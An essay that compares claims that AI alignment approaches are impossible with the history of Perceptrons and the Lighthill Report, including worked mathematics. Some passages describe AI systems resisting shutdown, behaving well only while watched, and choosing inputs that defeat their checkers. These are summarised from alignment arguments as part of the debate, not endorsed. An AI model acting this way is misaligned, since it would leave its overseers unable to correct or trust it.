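# Are Today's Alignment Impossibility Arguments Like Perceptrons and the Lighthill Report?

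## What is being claimed when an alignment approach is called impossible?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what its designers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces this concern, which predates the term "alignment", at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. The meaning of "intend" is open to dispute, since the target might be a user's literal instructions, the intention behind them, or something as broad as human values.

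Researchers have proposed many ways to align AI systems, and critics have called several of them hopeless. The three that come up most often are training on human feedback, looking inside the network, and building systems that accept correction. Strictly speaking, an impossibility argument is an argument that an approach cannot work at all, not just that it is hard or does not work yet. People use "impossible" far more loosely, which causes much of the disagreement.

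### Three approaches and the case against each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a real example from a public dataset, in which a user asked two models who the president of South Africa is. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

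Many such comparisons together train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments. It gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers predicts how often people choose one over the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should pick each one half the time. If one answer scores 2 points higher, people should pick it about 88% of the time. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

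The last step adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. This is where the method is weakest. The reward model is a guess at human judgment from a finite number of comparisons, and as Liu and colleagues note, a model under pressure to score well may exploit the mistakes in the guess without getting any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model $\pi$ moves away from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started as, and maximise

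$$\text{average reward} - \tau \cdot D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' answers are and $\tau$ sets how much that distance costs. According to Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this recipe made the success of ChatGPT possible. Today it is one stage of a longer process, which also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

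The best-known statement against current alignment techniques came from people who were using them. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so the current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally, based on its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it produces while processing a particular input). Researchers in its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's components that account for a particular behaviour. They hope to find out why a model behaves well, which matters if a badly aligned model could behave well while someone is watching. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations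 in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the optimistic view that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that it may be intractable to explain terabytes of weights briefly enough for a person to grasp. They say that for strategic purposes "we should assume it will not work out". They criticise the search for neurons and circuits, and favour interpretability that studies patterns of activity across many neurons at once.

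Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its overseers correct it, change it or shut it down. If training went somewhat wrong, a corrigible system would let people try again. The case against it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the problem for years. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". He argues that an agent that is good at reaching goals will resist shutdown, because it can reach almost no goal once it is switched off.

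### Four readings of "impossible"

The three claims are of different kinds, although they look alike. Calling an alignment approach "impossible" can mean at least four different things, which need very different evidence.

Read strictly, "it cannot work" covers every system that anyone could ever build by the approach, with any amount of time and ingenuity, so one working example refutes it. Claims this strong need a proof or something close to one. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty claimed impossibilities that bear on AI and records whether each has been proved. Many are marked as proved. "Uninterruptibility", the entry closest to the corrigibility claim, is marked as unproved, with the remark that results exist only under limited assumptions. "Unexplainability" is also marked as unproved. "Incomprehensibility" has one proved version, but it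 defines comprehending something as producing a proof, which is not what most people want from an explanation of a neural network.

The claim that alignment cannot be guaranteed is much weaker, and it could be true even if every system anyone builds turns out fine. Großmann moves between the two claims. The title calls alignment not solvable, but the text argues that it "cannot be reliably guaranteed across open-ended deployment conditions" and explicitly concedes that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that the results that come from logic rule out 100% guarantees. How much a missing guarantee matters depends on the stakes and the number of tries. Großmann points out that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

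A third reading, "it does not work yet", describes the state of the art at a particular time. The OpenAI sentence sounds final but belongs here, because it is about "our current alignment techniques", and in the same announcement OpenAI calls the problem tractable and aims to solve its core within four years. Hendrycks and Hiscott start from this reading too. They review a decade of disappointing interpretability methods and use that record, together with some general considerations about complex systems, to give advice about the future. The advice may be good, but it goes from what has happened so far to what will happen, and the record alone doesn't justify that step.

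Another claim is that an approach will not work in time. Yudkowsky says in the preamble to MIRI's essay that none of it is about anything being impossible in principle, though the essay reads like the most absolute of the three. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work. But nobody has that textbook, and researchers must get the answer right on the first attempt that matters, since a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody to try again. A claim like this could be true even if every technical obstacle had a neat solution, so judging it requires forecasting how quickly safety research and AI capabilities will each advance.

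The choice matters a lot for a claim such as "human feedback training will fail on systems much smarter than the people who judge them."

Nobody has established that the approach is impossible in the sense that it cannot work. OpenAI argues that the techniques will not scale because they rely on people's ability to supervise, and people will not be able to supervise much smarter systems reliably. The second premise is a prediction. It could turn out wrong if AI assistants helped supervisors find errors they would have missed, an idea known as scalable oversight, which OpenAI proposed to try in the same announcement.

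If the sentence means "cannot be guaranteed", it is almost certainly true, because a finite set of comparisons always leaves open how a model will behave on new questions. But this is equally true of models no smarter than their judges, which people use every day, so on this reading the sentence is not specifically about superintelligence.

If the claim means "does not work yet", it was true in July 2023, according to people working on the method. A later success would make it false from then on, but would not show that anyone was mistaken in 2023.

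If "impossible" means "will not work in time", the claim depends on when AI systems become too capable for their judges to evaluate and when a remedy arrives. In the 2023 AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike put OpenAI's own target for a remedy at mid-2027. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2050 could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether an approach will work in time.

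So a person can defend the sentence on the guarantee reading, where it is easy to defend, and then conclude that work on the approach should stop, which depends on the strict reading. Each step may look fine on its own.

### Proofs and what people infer from them

Some impossibility arguments do contain real theorems, and a few terms help to keep track of how far the theorems reach.

A scoped result is a proved statement about a precisely defined class of systems under stated assumptions. One example is *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper who can read the code must decide which ones may run. The rule might be that a program must never perform one forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, can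 sort all programs correctly if every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The proof assumes that the programming language can express any computation and that nothing limits how long a program runs. The paper notes that the theorem does not show that the AI agents people use today fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless.

An extrapolation is a conclusion about systems or methods outside the class that a result or observation covers. "So nobody can ever safely run code written by an AI" would be an extrapolation from Pérez-Acle's theorem. Extrapolating is legitimate, and any forecast about future AI has to do it, but the conclusion needs separate support because the proof applies only to the class it covers.

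A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. If it does stop, running it will show this, but no finite wait can show that it never will. If someone had a perfect checker, one could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle's theorem rests on the same fact. A program could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since the eighteenth century.

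A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Großmann cites the example of checking even simple properties of neural networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A correct method exists for an NP-hard problem of this sort, but it may take longer than anyone can wait. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same point about AI safety, that the safety of a fixed, finite system can be decidable and still, in the worst case, require more computation than is practical. Faster computers help a little with an intractable problem but cannot make an undecidable one decidable.

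Both words describe worst cases. A worst-case result concerns the hardest instance in a class and may be a poor guide to typical instances. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and with others built to run their checker and then act contrary to its verdict. He found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical", because random programs seldom triggered it.

Worst-case theorems often matter little in practice for ordinary software. Großmann fairly replies that anyone who asks for a general guarantee is asking about the worst case. Alignment also poses a more specific difficulty. Hard instances are rare among randomly drawn programs, but a capable system trying to get past its checkers would not choose at random. Whether the typical case or the worst case is relevant therefore depends partly on whether the system is already working against its inspectors, which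 is one of the things they are trying to find out.

### Why compare them with 1969 and 1973

AI research has faced arguments like this before. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early type of neural network, and in 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council on the state of AI. Both works combined solid findings with broader judgments about what a line of research could achieve, and later systems achieved more than those judgments allowed for.

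*Perceptrons* and the Lighthill Report make a useful pair because Minsky and Papert argued from theorems, while Lighthill argued from a record of what researchers had and had not managed to do. Today's arguments use the same two kinds of evidence. Pérez-Acle reasons from a proof, Hendrycks and Hiscott reason largely from ten years of disappointing projects, and Yudkowsky's case against corrigibility combines a theoretical argument about goals with MIRI's own failure to find a design that worked. We know how the two older critiques turned out, so we can find the sentence where each one went beyond its evidence. It is less clear how much that should count against anyone writing now, since people remember these two critiques largely because they went wrong.

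## What did Perceptrons prove, and what did its authors only guess?

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) goes beyond its evidence in one short passage of the last chapter, after more than two hundred pages of mathematics about a single kind of learning machine. Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had presented that machine, the perceptron, to the press in 1958, together with the US Navy, which paid for it. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron only learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and it answered correctly 97 times out of 100.

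*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with both sides of the dispute over perceptrons. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 perceptron researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines although "they didn't seem to be going anywhere". Minsky and Papert, both at MIT, wanted to work out what such machines could do in principle.

### One trained unit on top of fixed detectors

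The machine takes a picture made of $n$ points, each of them on (1) or off (0). Detectors come first. Each detector receives a fixed selection of the points and turns them into a 1 or a 0 by a fixed rule, such as "1 if all of these points are on". A single output unit multiplies each detector's result $\varphi_i(x)$ by a weight $a_i$, adds everything up, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

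$$a_1\varphi_1(x) + a_2\varphi_2(x) + \dots > \theta$$

Training adjusts the weights and the threshold but not the detectors. People call the machine a single-layer perceptron because it has only one layer of trainable connections.

The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that feed any one of its detectors, and the order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. Rosenblatt's Mark 1, built at Cornell, had a grid of 400 points and 512 detectors with at most 40 incoming connections each, so its order was at most 40. Minsky and Papert needed a limit of this kind because a detector that received the whole picture could compute the answer by itself. They wrote, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory." They were looking for tasks that a perceptron could do with small detectors no matter how large the picture became.

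They put no limit on the number of detectors, the size of the weights or the amount of training. So if a task needs a higher order than a machine has, no amount of training will find the right weights, because they don't exist.

### Exclusive-or

The best-known fact about perceptrons concerns a much smaller case, a threshold unit with two inputs and no detectors in between. Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Suppose that some weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and some threshold $\theta$ produced it. The four possible inputs would then require four inequalities:

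$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0) \to 0: &\quad 0 \le \theta \\
(1,0) \to 1: &\quad w_1 > \theta \\
(0,1) \to 1: &\quad w_2 > \theta \\
(1,1) \to 0: &\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last line.

One extra hidden unit solves the problem. It adds the two inputs and fires if the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both are on. The output unit also adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit fired, and fires if the total exceeds 0.5. When only one input is on, the total is 1, so the output unit fires. The total is 0 when both are on (1 + 1 − 2) or both are off, so the output unit doesn't fire.

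None of this was new in 1969. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain what single-layer networks lack, and noted that networks with several layers could produce any function. The perceptrons in the book can compute exclusive-or if one detector receives both inputs, because $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. In the book's terms, exclusive-or has order 2. The book's new results were about what happens as the number of inputs grows.

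### Parity and connectedness

Parity is the task of deciding whether an odd number of points are on. With two points it is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on $n$ points has order $n$, which means at least one detector must receive the entire picture. Yuxi Liu's *Reading Perceptrons* (2023) reconstructs the proof, which combines symmetry with a fact about polynomials from school algebra.

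Suppose a perceptron whose detectors each depend on at most $k$ points computes parity correctly for every picture. Any rule for $k$ on-off values can be written as a weighted sum of products of those values. For example, exclusive-or is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. We can therefore replace each detector with masks, which are detectors that fire exactly when every point in a given set of at most $k$ points is on. We can also include the threshold in the sum as a constant term, so that a positive total means "odd" and a negative total means "even".

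Rearranging the points of a picture doesn't change how many of them are on. A copy of the machine with its wiring rearranged would therefore also be right about every picture. Now average the totals of all the rearranged copies. Each total is on the correct side of zero, so the average is too, and in the averaged machine all masks of the same size have the same weight. Call that weight $b_j$ for masks of size $j$. A picture with $t$ points on makes $\binom{t}{j}$ of those masks fire, so the total depends only on $t$:

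$$f(t) = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2\binom{t}{2} + \dots + b_k\binom{t}{k}$$

This is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$. As $t$ runs from 0 to $n$, the correct answer alternates between even and odd, so $f$ has to cross zero $n$ times. A polynomial that crosses zero $n$ times has degree at least $n$, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

The Mark 1 could not compute parity, because it had 400 points and at most 40 connections per detector. Even a machine with wide enough detectors would need very large weights. If the totals for odd and even pictures must differ by at least 1, the largest weight in the averaged machine is at least $2^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of points. For 400 points, that number has 121 digits. For some specially constructed tasks, with limits on the shapes of the detectors, the weights must grow much faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. Minsky and Papert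 thought that this cast doubt on whether the machine was abstracting anything, since storing the weights could take more memory than a list of all the figures.

Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, is closer than parity to what vision requires. Rosenblatt had called the related problem of separating a figure from its background one of the "most baffling impediments" to his programme.

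It is easiest to see the difficulty when each detector covers only a small patch of the picture, so that none of them reaches both ends of a long figure. Minsky and Papert drew four figures with the same middle, two possible left ends and two possible right ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end joins it up, and changing both breaks it again. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the contributions of the detectors near the two versions of the left end, $R$ and $R'$ those on the right, and $M$ that of all the others. The machine would need

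$$L+R+M \le \theta, \quad L'+R+M > \theta, \quad L+R'+M > \theta, \quad L'+R'+M \le \theta$$

The first and last totals add up to at most $2\theta$, and the middle two add up to more than $2\theta$. This is a contradiction, because both sums equal $L+L'+R+R'+2M$. The problem is exclusive-or again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

The general theorem also covers detectors whose points are spread across the picture. It starts from a different task, which is to decide whether each of $m$ separate boxes of $4m^2$ points contains at least one active point. Averaging over rearrangements inside each box turns the machine's total into a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the numbers of active points, and this polynomial is negative exactly when some box is empty, meaning it has no active points. If the first box has $(t-1)^2$ active points, the second $(t-3)^2$, and so on up to $(t-2m+1)^2$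 in the last, then one box is empty when $t$ is an odd number from 1 to $2m-1$, and none is empty when $t$ is an even number from 0 to $2m$. The total therefore changes sign $2m$ times as $t$ goes from 0 to $2m$, so its degree in $t$ is at least $2m$. Because the numbers of active points are squares, that degree is also at most $2k$, so $k$ must be at least $m$.

A machine that recognises connectedness could solve the box problem. The boxes are the even rows of a grid $4m^2$ points wide and $2m+1$ rows high, with every odd row completely filled in. The figure is connected exactly when each even row has at least one active point to join the lines above and below it. The grid has about $8m^3$ points, so the order that connectedness needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points in the picture. With $m = 50$, a picture of about a million points needs a detector that receives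 at least 50 of them. This is only a lower bound, and for a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, Minsky and Papert put the requirement at "many hundreds of points" for each detector.

An ordinary serial program doesn't have this difficulty. Liu describes the book's robot, which moves around the picture and determines whether the figure is connected while storing only two locations.

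The book also proves what perceptrons can do. Recognising the outline of a complete circle has order 4, and so does the Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. Minsky and Papert showed that if detectors of some fixed size can answer a purely topological question for pictures of any size, the answer depends only on the Euler number.

### "Sterile"

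These results apply only to a machine with one trained unit and fixed detectors of limited width. In chapter 13, Minsky and Papert turned to machines with more than one trained layer. They listed the perceptron's attractions, including its simplicity and its learning theorem, which guarantees that if suitable weights exist, training will find some after a finite number of corrections. In a passage Olazaran quotes in full, they wrote that there was "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over" to the version with many layers, and they called for research to explain or refute "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why nobody had found one.

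Nothing in the earlier chapters supports this judgement. The theorems do not cover machines whose hidden layers learn, and everyone in the field knew that extra layers could compute things a single layer could not. The open question was how to train them. Minsky later told Olazaran that the book expressed doubt about "an efficient way to make multilayer networks learn", and that in the 1960s "efficiently" meant a few thousand trials.

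As a guess about training, the remark was reasonable for 1969, and Minsky and Papert presented it as a guess and asked for research that might overturn it. But "sterile" is a strong word for a line of work about which they had proved nothing, and the theorems around it made the guess seem better supported than it was.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected to this in a 1970 review. He wrote that perceptron researchers had seen the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as "the final structure". He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd, or which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. This second objection helps if the aim is to imitate human eyesight, as Rosenblatt's was, but not if the aim is to build a general-purpose machine.

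### Who had already left

*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter in a university course, gives the usual account of what happened next, which is that the theorems were correct, but people's interpretation of them led researchers to almost completely abandon neural network research for over a decade. But Olazaran found that the main American groups were in trouble several years before the book came out.

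At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group could train a network with two layers only if they kept one of the layers fixed. Widrow recalled that on the general problem they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 he moved on to adaptive antennas and filters, where his rule for training a single unit worked very well, and the rule was later used in telephone modems. The group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute also failed to train more than one layer. By 1966 its money for neural networks was running out, so it switched to building a robot with symbolic programs and hired one of Minsky's students for the project. Rosenblatt carried on until his death in 1971, with plans for a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak. But Marvin Denicoff, who handled funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money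 well before *Perceptrons* appeared.

So the book marked a decline that had already begun. The dates alone make a good case for this, and Widrow's testimony strengthens it. He had left a field that later succeeded, so he had good reason to blame his critics, but he blamed his own lack of success. Some evidence points the other way. Minsky had been attacking perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, published some of his main objections in 1961, and advised the Stanford Research Institute group as a consultant. Olazaran accepts that these arguments contributed to the crisis long before the book came out.

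The book may also have had more influence on researchers who might have returned to neural networks than on those who left in 1965 and 1966. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks through the 1970s, later complained of the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, were able to cite the absence of a specific rival theory of intelligence as evidence for their own approach. None of this shows how many people the book kept away.

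### Backpropagation and the doubts of 1988

Widrow and the others had used units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1. With such a unit a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so a training procedure gets no hint about which way to move. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the abrupt step with a smooth S-shaped curve. They could then calculate how much each weight contributed to the network's error, even in the hidden layers, where nobody knows in advance what the right output would be. A hidden unit $j$ with output $o_j$ gets its share of the blame from the units $k$ that it feeds:

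$$\delta_j = o_j(1-o_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight of the connection from $j$ to $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the error that the method has already assigned to unit $k$. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, which is why the method is called backpropagation. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error of the unit it leads to and the signal it carries. In 1962 Rosenblatt had suggested sending errors backwards, but he had no procedure that worked reliably. Paul Werbos had developed an equivalent method in the 1970s but failed to interest neural network researchers in it.

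A small network learned exclusive-or in 2,232 trials and the parity of four inputs in 45,200. Rumelhart and his colleagues admitted that their method could get stuck short of the best solution, but said that this seldom happened in practice. They concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism "was misplaced". They had shown that training often worked, although they had not found the powerful convergence theorem that the 1969 passage mentions.

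In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert argued that backpropagation is a form of hill-climbing, the old method of making small changes and continuing in whichever direction helps. In their experience, hill-climbing almost always became impractical on large and complex problems. They said nobody could tell whether 45,200 trials for four inputs was a good or bad result without understanding why it took so many.

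That was a fair question, and the experiments of 1986 were far too small to settle it. But the forecast about scale was wrong. Developers now use backpropagation to train language models with many layers on human feedback.

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) also answered the charge that he and Minsky had tried to kill neural networks. He retold the story as a version of Snow White in which two sister sciences, one building minds from networks and the other from programs, compete for the Pentagon's money, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsman sent to murder the first. Papert admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and said that part of the motive was to stop money and effort from going into misleading practical uses of networks. But he said most of the motivation came from more fundamental concerns, such as how to balance romanticism and rigour in judging the first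 steps of a young field. He and Minsky, he said, were trying to find out what neural networks were good for, while others asked whether they were good at all. By his count, more than half of *Perceptrons* consists of findings in the perceptron's favour. He blamed the culture of AI for this misreading of the book, because researchers who were looking for one universal mechanism took a limit on a simple network as a verdict on all networks.

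This account is partly right, since the book does contain positive theorems that would surprise a reader who knew only the legend. It is harder to accept as a description of what Minsky and Papert wanted at the time. In a 1981 magazine profile, before the revival of neural network research, Minsky said, sounding rather pleased, that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". Olazaran notes that by 1988 both men had good reason to distance themselves from the rejection of the whole field.

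Papert also unintentionally undercut the original guess. He argued that faster computers could not explain the revival, because the new demonstrations ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If so, someone could have tested the guess about a year after he and Minsky published it.

### What is left of the book

The mathematics in *Perceptrons* has held up, including the results on parity and connectedness. When Liu worked through it in 2023, he found one false proof, of a theorem late in the book that extends the symmetry argument to infinite pictures. The theorem may still be true, and nothing else in the book depends on it.

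The theorems in *Perceptrons* apply even to the parity network of 1986. Once trained, it was a set of four hidden units feeding one output unit, the kind of machine Minsky and Papert analysed. Their theorem therefore implies that at least one hidden unit received all four inputs, as one must in any network of that shape that computes the parity of four inputs. The theorem didn't cover whether hidden units could learn what to detect. Minsky and Papert guessed that work on this would lead nowhere, and many of their readers believed they had proved it. The nine-unit network of 1986 showed that both were wrong, because its hidden units had learned what to detect.

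## What did the Lighthill report argue, and which parts held up?

Unlike Minsky and Papert, James Lighthill had never worked on AI before he assessed it. He was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. The Science Research Council, the main source of money for British university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research, so its head, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an outsider's survey. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, the council also feared that British AI was not delivering what it had promised, and researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers.

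Lighthill finished his report in July 1972. He based it on two months of reading and correspondence, and called it a "highly personal view". The council published it early the next year, along with four replies, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). In one reply, Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions.

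The historian Jon Agar doubts that the survey was as independent as it looked. In *What is science for?* (2020), he argues from Lighthill's papers that the council steered Lighthill at the start. He also traces the criticisms to a principle that Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. If Agar is right, part of the verdict reflected Lighthill's general view of science and would have changed little whatever the machines could do.

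### Automation, brains and the bridge

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading typed characters, translating, or working out the structure of a chemical compound. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, including human psychology. He thought both had clear aims and some respectable achievements, though fewer than people had hoped.

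Lighthill put the rest in category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot he meant anything that imitates human abilities without trying to replace people in useful work, so B included chess programs as well as machines with cameras and arms. He wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. He thought B was justified mainly by what it could contribute to A and C, and he concluded that it was failing as a bridge. He expected AI to split up over the next 25 years, with A moving closer to engineering and C to psychology and neurobiology, while B lost prestige and then money.

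Lighthill's argument depends heavily on these categories, because research that exists only to serve two other fields will look bad if those fields can manage without it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research, which had its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, connects aircraft engineering with the study of bird flight, and that AI was looking for a theory of that kind. Michie had himself drawn a similar map in the 1960s, with automation and brain research at two ends and a question mark on the link between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have got his map from it, directly or indirectly.

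### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. If a program has $n$ options at every step and a solution takes $r$ steps, there are $n^r$ paths to consider, a number that grows exponentially with $r$. A program that reasons by general logic has to search through combinations of everything it knows, so it fails as its knowledge grows, and faster computers barely help.

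The programs that succeeded had avoided the explosion in one of two ways. Some worked in a tiny world. Lighthill admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could hold a conversation in English, but only about blocks on a table. It also ran slowly, on a large computer. Other programs relied on knowledge people had put in by hand. Dendral, which infers the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings, worked because its makers had studied that problem in great detail. The best chess programs scored positions with a formula drawn entirely from human experience. Neither approach seemed to lead to a general-purpose program, because a wider world would bring the explosion back, and knowledge of chemistry doesn't help a program play chess. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

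The rapid growth of $n^r$ follows from arithmetic, but Lighthill never defined a class of programs and proved that all of them must search in this way. His other evidence was the record of projects tried by 1972 and the disappointment many researchers had confessed to him. This was good evidence about the methods they had used, but he went beyond it when he called the explosion a "general obstacle" to building systems that organise a large store of knowledge by themselves. The explosion is certainly an obstacle to going through the combinations one by one. Whether a system could organise the knowledge in some other way was an open question, and Sutherland called Lighthill's doubts on this point almost "an act of faith".

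### Eight moves ahead in chess

Chess shows how bad the explosion is and how much a good method can do about it. A typical position allows about 35 moves. To look eight moves ahead, four for each side, a program that tries everything must follow

$$35^8 \approx 2.25 \text{ trillion}$$

lines of play. At a million lines per second, far faster than any computer of 1973 could manage, this would take 26 days.

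In his reply to Lighthill, Michie listed a remedy called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a chess program has found a move that guarantees it an even game, then finds that one possible reply to a second move would make it lose its queen. It can drop the second move without checking the other 34 replies. The second move is already worse than the first, so skipping those replies cannot change the program's choice.

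Pruning saves most when the program happens to try the best moves first. It then needs to establish only two things. To show that it can get a certain score, it needs one good move at each of its own four turns, but it must check every reply, which makes $35^4$ lines, or about 1.5 million. To show that it cannot get more, it must check all its own moves but needs only one good reply to each, which is another $35^4$. The two sets have one line in common, so the total is

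$$35^4 + 35^4 - 1 \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

At a million lines per second, the program finishes in three seconds and gets the same answer as the full search.

The growth is still exponential. With ideal pruning, each extra move multiplies the work by about 6 on average instead of 35, so a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort. Looking 16 moves ahead would still take about 4.5 trillion lines. A real program also has to guess which moves are best, and if it tries them in the worst possible order, pruning saves nothing. Nor does pruning help the program judge who is winning at the end of each line, for which the programs of 1973 needed the formula that people had written. So Lighthill could have accepted everything in this example, but it does show that the number of possible paths can be a very poor measure of how hard a problem is.

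### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, thought Lighthill had missed the point of the field. He wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill had used the word to mean stored human knowledge, so he saw the spread of heuristics as a setback for AI. Even Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who basically agreed with Lighthill, mentioned a general result about heuristics by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael. A program that searches for a route using estimates of the remaining distance is sure to find the shortest route if the estimates are never too high.

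This part of the reply answers the charge that researchers had overlooked the combinatorial explosion, but it doesn't show that they had solved it. McCarthy had a stronger point about chess. Lighthill assumed that a program's skill lay in its formula for scoring positions. The first chess programmers had assumed so too, and it took experiments to show that the choice of what to search mattered more. Programs usually lost because they had failed to examine the right line of play.

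His main objection was that the three categories leave out AI's own subject, which is how to represent information and solve problems, regardless of who or what is solving them. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer. On this view, a chess program is an experiment, so complaining that it is neither useful nor a model of the brain makes little sense.

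McCarthy also conceded a good deal. He said that much AI work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes it without explaining what made it work. He said some researchers had been too optimistic about general methods for proving theorems, and others had published predictions based on a scheme meant to handle any problem, which failed along with the scheme. He called AI "only moderately successful" so far. He had bet £250 that chess programs would do better than experienced amateurs by 1978.

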